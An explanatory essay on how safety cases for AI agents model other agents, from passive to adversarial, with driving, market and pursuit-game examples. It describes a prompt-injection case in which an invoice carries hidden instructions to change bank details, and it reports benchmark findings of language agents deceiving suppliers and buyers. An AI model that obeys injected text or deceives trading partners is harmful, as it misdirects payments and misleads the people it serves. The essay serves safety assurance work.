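# How much adversary modeling a safety case for an AI agent needs

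## What a safety case assumes about other agents

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Regulators and company boards read safety cases before deciding whether systems such as nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and, more recently, driverless cars and AI models may run. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, changing files or steering a vehicle. Its setting contains other agents: people, programs and AI systems whose choices affect whether it stays safe. Anyone who writes a safety case for an AI agent therefore has to make assumptions about whether these others will ignore it, respond to it for reasons of their own, or try to make it fail. These assumptions matter because an agent that is safe when everyone ignores it may be unsafe when someone is trying to rob its owner.

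Safety cases began in Britain. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to 1965, when the nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The railways followed after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The idea was that a regulator should set the goal and the operator, who knows the system better, should show how the system meets it. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls the safety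 case the "center of gravity" of the draft rules.

Safety cases have critics, and even Habli and colleagues, who favor them, concede that there is no robust evidence that they work. They also concede that without the right habits of mind, a safety case can become mere paperwork. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan drew attention to that danger.

### Claim, argument, evidence and defeaters

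The main claim in a safety case is about outcomes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches such a claim for an imaginary general-purpose model, that the chance of it causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The argument breaks this claim into smaller and smaller ones until each can be checked directly against evidence, such as test results, expert reports or the findings of a red team (people or models who play the adversary in order to test a system). The paper treats the system as unsafe until the developer's argument shows otherwise, and it requires the case to state its scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds.

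A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who claims that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater, phrased as an "unless" clause, is the possibility of unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. It attacks the claim itself and is usually called a rebutting defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes it from undermining defeaters, which cast doubt on evidence (the wind gauge was faulty), and undercutting defeaters, which are gaps in an inference (calm flights at ten meters do not imply calm flights at a hundred). According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its developers have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted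 it as a residual doubt.

Other agents give rise to many defeaters. "Unless the supplier lies" has the same form as "unless the wind shears". The developer has to answer it only if the case covers lying suppliers, so Gohar and colleagues want each defeater to come with the operating context in which it applies. Without that context, a developer can dismiss any adversary a critic proposes as one who will never appear, and the critic can always propose a worse one.

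### Where the assumptions enter

A safety case's assumptions about other agents belong in its description of the environment. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make this description the first of eight steps in developing a critical system, and they include in it the other systems and people that the system meets. They start there because hazards lie in the environment. For the same reason, the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but never certifies software apart from its role in a particular airplane. They also report that no accident of a modern aircraft came from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements, which can rest on a wrong picture of the environment. A mistaken assumption about other agents is this type of error, and checking the code will not reveal it.

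Automated driving has the most developed vocabulary for such descriptions. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the vehicle standard SAE J3016, defines an operational design domain as the set of operating conditions a driving system is designed for. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* explains that a developer must then show that the vehicle is safe within those conditions, detects when they cease to hold, and then reaches a safe state. According to Sidley, the domain in the draft UN rules covers geography, roads, weather and light, as well as "other road users and traffic context".

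A list of road users does not describe how they will behave. For this reason, the British engineering group WMG proposed a change to the guidance on the UN rules in April 2026. An operational design domain does not define traffic behavior, so the safety case has to cover it separately. The proposal appears in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), part of GlobalAutoRegs' register of vehicle rule-making. Under another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the safety case would cover both road users who know the traffic rules and those, such as children and animals, whom nobody can expect to respond predictably. A driver who knows the rules but wants a collision does not fit well into either group.

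Descriptions of the environment for software agents have the same gap, and it is often wider. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends the operational design domain from driving to AI in general and adds a category for users and agents. That category lists roles such as end user, data owner and human overseer, but doesn't cover how they behave. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) goes further for banks. Where several agents work together, its domain includes the channel between them, with its messages, delegated tasks and transfers of credentials. By contrast, the worked example of a coding agent in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists "the internet and the broader network", which includes everyone who can publish a web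 page, among the things that the case relies on without assuring.

Some writers explicitly state their assumptions about how others will behave. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) makes "justify deployment assumptions" a separate step, and one of its examples is the assumption that companies with permission to retrain a model will follow the terms of service. Stating this assumption plainly prompts readers to ask what happens if one company breaks those terms.

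### A purchasing agent

Consider a firm that uses an AI agent for routine buying. The agent reads mail from suppliers and negotiates with their AI sales agents. It places orders by itself up to a fixed limit and asks an employee above that. It fails if it pays for goods the firm does not want, sends money to the wrong account, or reveals the highest price the firm would accept.

Many other agents affect the purchasing agent's work. Suppliers' sales staff write to it, and suppliers' AI agents seek higher prices. The firm's own employees request goods and approve large orders, while rival buyers compete for the same stock. Payment and catalog services process what the agent sends them. Anyone who learns the purchasing address can also write to it, including a fraudster posing as a supplier.

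The order limit helps because it holds whatever these parties do, but the safety case still needs assumptions about them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that a payment recorded within budget does not establish that the service charged no additional fees; that depends on the service. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) would bar agents from making an irreversible external payment without a person's authorization or a verifiable way to roll it back. No person authorizes the purchasing agent's orders below the limit, so its safety case has to rely on the limit, cancellation rights, and some account of how suppliers and strangers behave.

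### The claim in one formula

Let π (pi) stand for the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does given everything it has received so far. Let b stand for a behavior of all the other agents together, and let B be the allowed set: the behaviors against which the safety claim is meant to hold. The claim is then

∃π ∀b ∈ B: no failure occurs when π meets b.

The condition is that there is a single policy π for the agent under which no failure occurs, whichever behavior in the allowed set B the other agents follow. In a safety case for a deployed agent, the developer chooses a particular π and tries to show that it meets this condition. If no such π exists, no safety case can succeed under that B, however much testing the developer does.

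Because π comes before b, a single policy has to handle every behavior b without knowing in advance which one it faces. If the order were reversed, the claim would be much weaker, because it would only require that each behavior have some policy that handles it. The firm could then have one policy for honest suppliers, which pays invoices on sight, and another for dishonest ones, which calls to confirm the bank details. But an agent that cannot tell from an invoice which kind of supplier sent it could not choose between the two policies.

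Enlarging B never makes the safety claim easier to establish, because any policy that is safe against the larger set is also safe against the smaller one. As B grows, fewer policies may pass, and eventually those that do may be useless. For example, an agent that buys nothing never pays a fraudster, so the developer needs a separate requirement that the agent do its job. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says of robots that safety does not mean refusing every uncertain request.

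Few real safety cases can promise that failure never occurs, so they usually set a ceiling on its probability that must hold for each behavior b in B. Clymer and colleagues use an illustrative ceiling of 0.1% for catastrophes over the deployment period. This claim also lapses if the other agents do something outside B. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) similarly argues that a system running outside its operational design domain loses every guarantee that depends on that domain, even if it is physically capable of the task.

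The common assumptions about other agents are three ways of choosing B.

- Under a passive model, other agents act without regard to what the deployed agent does. Mail arrives and prices move as they would have done anyway, and B is a collection of such courses of events.
- Under a reactive model, other agents respond to the deployed agent in pursuit of their own ends, without aiming at harm. A supplier's AI agent raises its price when it notices that the buyer is in a hurry. B contains responses that make sense given those ends.
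- Under an adversarial model, other agents choose, within stated limits, whatever is worst for safety. B contains everything the limits permit.

These sets do not always run from lenient to strict. A reactive model that assumes oncoming drivers will brake for the vehicle is more lenient than a passive model in which they carry straight on. A passive model can also be strict, even though the other agents in it ignore what the policy does. If a clever opponent can make a fixed policy with no randomness fail, then blindly replaying the opponent's moves from the same starting point will make it fail again. A developer who checks every possible course of events for such a policy has therefore covered the clever opponent too. Passive models are easier to satisfy because, in practice, developers check only the likely courses of events or average over them.

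### What an adversarial model has to fix

"Whatever is worst" needs limits. If the opponent can do anything, including walking into the firm and typing the payment order himself, the formula is false for every policy π. A threat model sets the limits, and it has to specify five things.

| Part | Question | A possible answer for a hostile sender of mail |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What can the opponent do? | Send any text or attachment to the purchasing address, but not log in to the firm's systems |
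| Knowledge | What does the opponent know? | That an AI agent reads the mail, and what its order limit is |
| Aim | What does the opponent want? | A payment to an account of his own |
| Budget | What can the opponent spend? | A thousand messages over one month |
| Coordination | With whom does the opponent act? | Two real suppliers who share the proceeds |

Omitting any one assumption about other agents can undermine a safety case's claim, and coordination is easy to forget. Suppose an agent can spend at most $5,000 per order. One dishonest supplier can take at most $5,000 with a single bad order, but ten working together can take $50,000 without any order exceeding the limit. Hsu and colleagues list both transaction caps and velocity caps, which restrict how fast money can move, among the controls on an agent's tools. A developer who assumed that opponents act alone might see no need for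 velocity caps.

Older industries use a "design basis" to decide which events a system must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that nuclear plant designers choose justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami or the biggest projectile that could hit the reactor building, and that security engineers do the same with "design basis threats". What counts as credible is a matter of judgment. Bloomfield and Rushby add that events can vary along many dimensions, and that for AI it may be difficult to list enough of them. They recommend planning for resilience and recovery when events exceed the design basis. In the purchasing case, that might mean having a bank that can recall a transfer, or an insurer.

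### Accidents and attacks in one argument

Engineers have traditionally handled safety and security in separate departments. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes the two by intent, with safety covering accidents and security covering attacks. Khlaaf, like Bloomfield and Rushby, distinguishes them by the direction of harm. Safety concerns harm that the system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system.

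For an agent that reads text from strangers, the two ways of drawing the line give different results. Suppose a fraudster hides a sentence in an invoice telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent obeys. This is a prompt injection, meaning text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The attack came from the environment, but the agent made the payment with its ordinary powers. An honest supplier's clumsy wording could cause the same wrong payment by accident. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) lists code-hosting, messaging, payment and search tools among the channels through which such text can arrive.

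Accidents and attacks also belong in one argument because an attacker can undermine the evidence about accidents. The purchasing agent might misread only one ordinary invoice in a million, which may be an excellent rate for accidents. But software, as Khlaaf stresses, fails systematically, meaning that a particular cause produces the failure and remains until somebody changes the design. An attacker who finds the wording that triggers the error can send it repeatedly, and the one-in-a-million figure, though correct for ordinary invoices, no longer describes the firm's risk. Clymer and colleagues describe a related gap, in which users collectively put more effort into finding a model's weak points than its evaluators did. If the safety team relies on the error rate and the security team never sees it, nobody is in a position to notice the defeater.

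Khlaaf proposes treating a threat as one type of hazard, so that the threat model is part of the wider safety assessment and informs it. She warns against making the safety assessment part of the threat model, because a threat model by itself does not measure the harm a system can do when nobody attacks it. Hsu and colleagues instead wrote an assurance document for financial agents that covers transaction caps and the validation of messages between agents but leaves the adequacy of cybersecurity out of scope. A firm that adopted it for the purchasing agent would need another document for attacks, and somebody would have to check that both make the same assumptions about who writes the mail. The choice of assumption for the suppliers, their AI agents and the strangers is still open, and it can differ between them.

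## Other agents that ignore the system and other agents that respond to it

The easiest assumption to make about other agents, such as suppliers or drivers, is the passive model, in which they do what they were going to do anyway. Developers fill in the other agents' moves in several ways. They may write down a fixed forecast, such as a car that holds its lane and speed or a supplier whose prices rise 2% a year. They may add random noise to the forecast, with errors whose size doesn't depend on what the agent does. Or they may play back a recording of what people actually did.

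### Where recordings fail

A recording looks realistic because a real person made every move in it, but that person was responding to the original driver rather than the system being tested. For example, a test vehicle might record the car behind it, and a simulator might then replace the test vehicle's driver with a new driving system. If the new system slows down earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car keeps its recorded speed and hits the test vehicle from behind.

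In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They rebuilt recorded drives as simulated scenes and ran four driving systems through them, once with replayed traffic and once with responsive traffic, for 656 pairs of runs. The responsive cars keep to their recorded routes and speeds until something blocks them, then brake using a standard car-following formula. With replayed traffic, 39% to 47% of runs ended in a collision, and the tested car was not at fault in 195 of these collisions. Of those 195, 98% were rear-end hits, and only 6% came after the tested car had braked hard. Responsive traffic cut the number of collisions that were not the tested car's fault to 9.

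Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 under replay to 139 when other agents responded to it. Li and colleagues conclude that replay under-counts these collisions, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to +10 percentage points, so chance could explain the rise. The four driving systems ranked in the same order either way. Replay may be enough for a developer who only wants to choose between systems, but not for one who needs a collision rate for a safety case. Dropping rear-end hits from the count doesn't solve the problem, because a few may come from a real fault in the tested car, such as braking for no reason.

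Replay can also make a driving system look better than it is. A recorded driver who braked to let the test vehicle merge will brake again at the same moment, even if the system being tested never signals. Some evidence comes from nuPlan, a driving benchmark that scores systems from 0 to 100 on progress, safety margins, speed limits and comfort. *CaRL* (2025) reports that systems trained to imitate human drivers scored 85 to 90 in replayed traffic but did worse when the traffic responded. One of them, Diffusion Planner, fell from 90 to 83, while PDM-Closed, a rule-based system, scored above 92 in both kinds of traffic.

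Simulated traffic that responds to the agent can also be unrealistic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced nuPlan's real-world benchmark, reports that nuPlan's reactive cars follow the center of the lane and keep their distance by formula. Its pedestrians and cyclists don't react, because the designers considered their behavior "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the formula with a learned model of traffic to make the test more realistic and fair. Two developers could both report results "with reactive traffic" and mean different things, so a safety case has to specify the traffic model too.

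### What makes a model reactive

A reactive model must include a rule for how the other agents respond to the deployed agent. The rule from game theory is best response, where another agent picks the behavior b that maximizes its own payoff, U(π, b), given the deployed agent's policy π. An adversary also responds to the deployed agent, but picks the b that maximizes the chance of failure, F(π, b), within the limits of the threat model.

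The two models differ in the opponent's aim. A driver who cuts in to save ten seconds may make the same move as one who cuts in to stage an insurance claim. But they respond differently when the incentives change, since only the hurried driver stops if cutting in no longer saves time.

A developer can fit a model of people's behavior to data instead of assuming that they maximize anything. In Li and colleagues' model of pedestrians, the probability that a person at the curb steps into the road within a short time Δt is 1 − exp(−λΔt). The rate λ depends on the gap to the nearest approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is yielding, how long the person has waited, whether there is a crosswalk, the distance to the curb and the person's walking speed. They fitted the weights of these factors to recorded crossings, but the recordings contained few yielding vehicles, so they had to assume the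 weight for yielding. In their simulations, pedestrians stepped out earlier in 92% of the cases in which the car yielded, and that figure partly reflects the assumed weight. For a very cautious car, this is the weight an assessor would most want to estimate from data.

Developers often test software agents with simulated users, which are language models told to play a customer or a supplier with a given budget and personality. Unlike a recording, a simulated user can respond to anything the agent writes. But its replies show only how one language model plays a supplier, and real suppliers may be less patient or less honest.

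When the developer fits any of these models before deployment, the data come from people responding to the drivers and buyers they already know. Once the new agent is in use, people learn how it behaves and change their own behavior. Collecting more data before launch won't fix this weakness, because nobody has encountered the agent yet.

### Chicken with a machine that always gives way

The game of chicken shows how this learning works. A person and a machine meet where a road narrows, and each either gives way or pushes in. The table gives the person's payoff first and the machine's second.

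| | Machine gives way | Machine pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| Person gives way | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Person pushes in | 5, 1 | −2, −2 |

Let p be the probability that the machine gives way. A person who gives way can expect 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p. A person who pushes in can expect 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2. Pushing in is better whenever p is above 3/4. If the machine always gives way, pushing in earns 5 and giving way earns 4, so people who meet it often enough learn to push in. This lowers the machine's payoff from 4 to 1 and the total from 8 to 6, even though none of these people wants a crash.

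The machine would have to push in more than a quarter of the time to make giving way worthwhile for people. Until people learn that it does, some will push in at the same moment as the machine, and both will lose. A regulator would probably not approve of teaching people this way.

Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, studied this problem for a large population of people and machines. The people adjust their behavior by standard learning rules from evolutionary game theory. They consider only their own rewards and ignore the small risk of a crash, which the machines can estimate. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the machines always give way, the share of people who give way falls toward zero. The proof requires that pushing in is the best response to someone who gives way, and that giving way is the best response to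 someone who pushes in. Both conditions hold in the table above. The proof also assumes that people learn slowly, so they don't change their behavior after one meeting with a machine that gives way, but many such meetings convince them that it always will.

They then simulated two cars on a narrow paved road with gravel beside it. When the human driver pushes in, the cautious car has to move onto the gravel and drive very slowly. They varied the speeds, steering noise and fuel costs to produce four types of encounter with different crash risks.

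| Type | Both give way | One pushes in | Both push in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00078 | 0.00109 | 0.00147 |
| B | 0.00147 | 0.00134 | 0.00172 |
| C | 0.00058 | 0.00073 | 0.00150 |
| D | 0.00057 | 0.00044 | 0.00077 |

A machine that always gives way ends up in the middle column in every type. That outcome is riskier than both sides giving way in types A and C, but it is the safest one available in types B and D. Zhang and colleagues also designed a policy that gives way less often while too many people are pushing in. In type A, this policy gets people to give way again, while the machine gives way about 74% of the time. By the figures in the table, the crash risk is then about 0.00086, compared with 0.00109 for the machine that always gives way.

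The study had no human subjects, each driver had only two options, and the choice of parameters produced the four types, so it can't show how common each type is on real roads. Zhang and colleagues do cite some evidence from people. In an experiment by Shirado and Christakis, software players always cooperated with a group of humans, and most of the humans eventually stopped cooperating with them.

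The timing of measurements matters for a safety case. In the type A simulation, 90% of people give way at the start, which puts the crash risk at about 0.00081. After people have learned, the risk is about a third higher, even though the car hasn't changed. A developer who set a ceiling of 0.001 and measured in the first month would have reported that the car met it, but the risk would later have exceeded it. A purchasing agent can be exploited in the same way. If it pays any surcharge under $50 to avoid an argument, suppliers will learn to add a $49 surcharge.

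### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Testing an agent with many kinds of partner is one way to guard against a wrong model of other agents. Melting Pot does this for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios, intended to require an understanding of trust, forgiveness, stubbornness and deception. Under the protocol in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), agents are trained and tested in the same game world, but the test adds players they have never met. Poor results are then more likely to come from the unfamiliar players than from an unfamiliar environment.

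*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language agents. In a 2024 contest, 25 teams built agents on the same small language model and entered them in text games about haggling, strikes, alliances and choosing a pub. The organizers wrote background players with habits such as naive altruism or stubbornness, and kept the final scenarios secret. The tested agent joins a majority of strangers in "visitor" mode, while copies of it form the majority in "resident" mode. A purchasing agent would be a visitor on its first day in the market and a resident if most other buyers later adopted it.

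The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Several teams reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which suggests they had tuned their agents to the practice partners. A safety case that cites only tests with partners the developer knew in advance would have the same flaw.

Passing such a test supports a claim about partners who resemble those in the test, and the strength of the claim depends on how many there were. The test had 14 secret scenarios. Even if these were independent trials and an agent passed all of them, its true failure rate with partners of that kind could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. To support a failure rate below one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Both figures assume that the partners in deployment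 come from the same population as those in the test. They don't apply to a partner who has studied the agent, let alone one trained to beat it.

### Markets run by language agents

Since 2025, researchers have tested language agents in markets where they trade with other language agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings, and in the main run the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran versions in which some people had a weaker model without knowing it. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals as equally fair. If the purchasing firm tests its agent against weak sales agents, it may underestimate how much the agent will overpay, and its employees may not notice the overpayment.

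The market in *Project Deal* was friendly, but in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) some of the simulated restaurants and contractors advertised with fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors. The strongest models of the time mostly ignored these tricks, while weaker ones more often paid the businesses that used them. But every model tended to accept the first offer it received, which gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Real sellers would learn to put speed ahead of quality and price, but the simulated market was static, with no learning on either side. The results therefore show an opening for exploitation, as in the game of chicken, but not how far the exploitation would go.

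In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how the sellers' conduct changes with their instructions. They built simulated second-hand markets of 100 language agents and had five models each run the same 20 traders in turn. These traders received ordinary instructions, either alone or with sales deadlines or orders to exploit others. Even under the ordinary instructions alone, which required truthfulness, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Deadlines raised the number of these attempts from 71 to 107, although nobody had told the agents to break a rule.

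Orders to exploit others had a larger effect. The platform recorded some sales as complete even though the item was unavailable or the seller had overstated its condition. These bad sales rose from 15.4% to 33.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals. The share rose from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% for GPT-5.5. A test with only GPT-5.5 sellers would have made the market look much safer for buyers.

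### A supplier that misleads only when it pays

Language agents can cheat without being told to. In September 2026, the testing company Andon Labs gave three new models a simulated vending machine business and told them to make as much money as they could in a year. All three deceived suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that some of the simulated suppliers are adversarial. The models may therefore have had more reason to deceive than they would in an honest market.

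Suppose the purchasing agent deals with a supplier's agent that tells the truth when the truth sells and misleads when misleading sells better. Judged by its aim, the supplier's agent is reactive rather than adversarial, because it seeks revenue and gains nothing from the buyer's loss as such. The buyer can therefore influence its behavior by changing what is profitable. If overstating the quality of a delivery earns the supplier an extra $200 when nobody notices and costs it $1,800 in lost business when somebody does, misleading is profitable only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. A buyer who inspects one delivery in five can then expect honesty. An adversary that wanted the buyer to fail would accept the $1,800 loss to achieve that.

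Wang and colleagues' results give this reasoning some support. In the platform's records, the tested agents earned an average of $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 under orders to exploit others. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the earnings assuming that buyers who inspected a bad item would refuse it, the gain almost vanished, with averages of $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under orders to exploit.

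But the same experiment shows that predicting a supplier's conduct from its incentives is risky. The sellers faced the same market and the same orders, yet some models cheated far more than others. So the safety case should include in the allowed set any deception that the supplier could plausibly believe would be profitable. It should not assume that the supplier's agent will calculate correctly and stay honest whenever honesty pays.

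For some failures, it makes no difference whether a safety case models a supplier as reactive or as an adversary. When the purchasing agent overpays, the supplier gains every dollar the firm loses, so the supplier's best response is also the worst case for the firm. The firm should then plan for an adversary, even if the supplier is friendly. The two models give different results for harms that earn the supplier nothing, such as a shipment that arrives on time but contains a sabotaged part. A profit-seeking supplier has no reason to send that shipment, so a safety case with a reactive model of suppliers can leave it out.

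## The worst-case opponent in pursuit games

When a developer does have to plan for an adversary, it is hard to know what the worst behavior would be, but for some problems the developer can calculate it. The method goes back to Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician who joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, in 1948. *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* dates his first paper on the subject, "Games of pursuit", to November 1951. The theory did not appear outside RAND until 1965, in the book *Differential games*.

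In a pursuit game, one player tries to catch the other, who tries to get away. In one of Isaacs's examples, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian who is slower than the car but can turn more sharply. The players' interests are exactly opposed, so neither has reason to bargain or signal. Isaacs wanted to know from which starting positions the pedestrian can escape however well the driver drives.

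A safety claim has the same form if the deployed agent is the pedestrian, all the other agents together are the driver, and capture is failure. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The analysis treats the second aircraft as a pursuer trying to close that distance. Nobody believes its pilot wants this, but an aircraft that can keep clear of such a pilot can keep clear of any pilot with the same equipment. The same reasoning covers wind, which doesn't react to the aircraft, because whatever the aircraft does, one of the possible gusts would be the worst for it.

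### Margin, value and safe set

The state x is everything about the present that affects what can happen next, such as positions and speeds. In each step, the agent chooses a move u and the pursuer chooses a move d from D, the set of moves that the allowed set permits. A rule f, called the dynamics, then gives the next state, f(x, u, d).

The safety margin ℓ(x) measures how far a state is from failure. It is negative when failure has occurred and zero or more otherwise. For the two aircraft, it could be the distance between them minus five miles.

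The margin describes only the present. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, point out that a drone flying toward an obstacle too fast to avoid it is already unsafe, though it hasn't hit anything. The value function V(x) takes the future into account. It is the smallest margin that will occur from state x onward, when the agent does its best to keep that number high and the pursuer does its best to bring it down:

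V(x) = max over π, min over b ∈ B, of the smallest ℓ reached from x onward.

If V(x) is negative, the pursuer can force a failure. Otherwise, the agent can avoid failure whatever the pursuer does. The safe set is the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0, which are exactly the states from which the claim "∃π ∀b ∈ B: no failure" is true.

Nobody can try every policy against every behavior. The Isaacs equation makes the calculation manageable by looking one step ahead:

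V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

It is easiest to read from the inside out. For each move u the agent could make, the pursuer chooses the most damaging reply d. The agent then chooses the move whose worst reply leaves the highest value. The result cannot exceed the present margin ℓ(x), because the run includes the present.

A computer can solve the equation backward in time. With no steps left, the value is the margin itself, so V₀ = ℓ. The computer puts V₀ into the right-hand side to get V₁, the value with one step left, and repeats this until the values stop changing. The starting point matters because the equation also has false solutions. For example, a table with −1,000 in every entry satisfies it, as long as no margin is lower than that. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues,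 2018) removes the false solutions by making distant failures count for slightly less than near ones. With this discount, the calculation reaches the same answer from any starting guess. The discount also makes it possible to use reinforcement learning when nobody can write down the dynamics.

The order of "max" and "min" in the equation gives the pursuer the advantage of seeing the agent's current move, but not its later ones, before choosing his own. Suppose a robot and a hostile person meet in a narrow passage, and each steps left or right. A person who sees the robot's step first can always block it. If they had to step at the same moment, a robot that chose at random would get past half the time. Under the Isaacs equation, the encounter counts as lost, so the agent gains nothing from surprise. But a safety claim that passes this test does not depend on keeping the agent's policy secret.

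### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot in a long corridor must keep at least 1 m from a person, and can retreat at up to 1 m/s. If g is the gap between them in meters, the safety margin is g − 1. The person may approach at up to 1.5 m/s for 4 seconds. The robot's best move is to retreat at full speed and the person's worst move is to approach at full speed, so the gap shrinks by 0.5 m each second. In steps of one second, the Isaacs equation gives:

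- V₀(g) = g − 1
- V₁(g) = min{g − 1, V₀(g − 0.5)} = g − 1.5
- V₂(g) = g − 2
- V₃(g) = g − 2.5
- V₄(g) = g − 3

The starting gap must therefore be at least 3 m. If the person's top speed is 0.8 m/s, the gap grows by at least 0.2 m each second while the robot retreats. The gap is then smallest at the start, so a starting gap of 1 m is enough. If the person's top speed v is above 1 m/s and they have T seconds, the smallest safe starting gap is 1 + (v − 1)T m.

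| Person's top speed | Time allowed | Smallest safe starting gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | No limit | 1 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 4 s | 3 m |
| 2 m/s | 4 s | 5 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 60 s | 31 m |
| 1.5 m/s | No limit | No gap is safe |

The time allowed matters only if the person is faster than the robot. The whole claim then depends on it, so the developer has to explain why someone would chase the robot for 4 seconds and then stop. One good reason might be that the robot can always reach a door within 4 seconds and close it.

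The calculation changes again when there are two people, one on each side of the robot. If each walks at 0.8 m/s, neither could catch the robot alone, but together they close the gap between them at 1.6 m/s, and the robot needs that gap to be at least 2 m. For a robot in the middle to be safe for 4 seconds, they must start at least 8.4 m apart. With no time limit, no starting distance is enough. A developer who checked each person separately would have approved the robot. The pursuit game handles this case correctly only if the developer combines all the other agents into a single pursuer.

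### Safety filters

Solving the game yields the agent's safest policy as well as the safe set, but that policy does nothing except avoid failure. In the corridor it would back away from everyone and never deliver anything. A safety filter lets the agent work normally and steps in only when necessary. It has three parts:

- a fallback policy, which tries only to avoid failure;
- a monitor, which checks whether the fallback could still avoid failure after the move the agent proposes;
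- a rule for stepping in, which lets the move through if it passes the check and replaces it if it doesn't.

Suppose the person may approach at 1.5 m/s for 4 more seconds, and the robot is set to move toward the person at 1 m/s for the next second. From a gap of 5 m, the worst case leaves 2.5 m, exactly what the robot needs for the remaining 3 seconds, so the filter allows the move. From 4.9 m, the move could leave the robot 0.1 m short. The simplest rule would then switch to the fallback and send the robot backward. A gentler rule would make the smallest sufficient change, slowing the robot to 0.9 m/s. Control barrier functions, a common type of filter, work in this gentler way by limiting how fast the system can approach the edge of a safe set.

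Hsu and colleagues show in their review that a perfect filter exists in principle. It overrides the agent only when the agent's move would leave the largest possible safe set. With such a filter, the developer can replace the task policy, for example with a newer language model, without redoing the argument in the safety case, as long as the filter, the dynamics and the allowed set stay the same.

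The fallback need not be the best possible one, but a poor one can make the filter intervene much more often. If the robot's fallback is to stop rather than retreat, a person who approaches at 1.5 m/s for 4 seconds covers 6 m, so the robot needs a gap of 7 m instead of 3. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by their "filter-inactive sets", the situations in which each filter does not intervene.

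According to *Physical AI* (2026), a filter also needs fresh estimates of the state, justified bounds on their errors, and a fallback for when the computation fails. If the robot and the person are moving toward each other at 1 and 1.5 m/s, a reading that is half a second old overstates the gap by 1.25 m.

### Conversation as a pursuit game

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, extended this framework from vehicles to AI systems that talk with people. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The child may follow the harmless-sounding advice "take a bowl" by putting a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that looked ahead would change the advice to "take a microwave-safe bowl".

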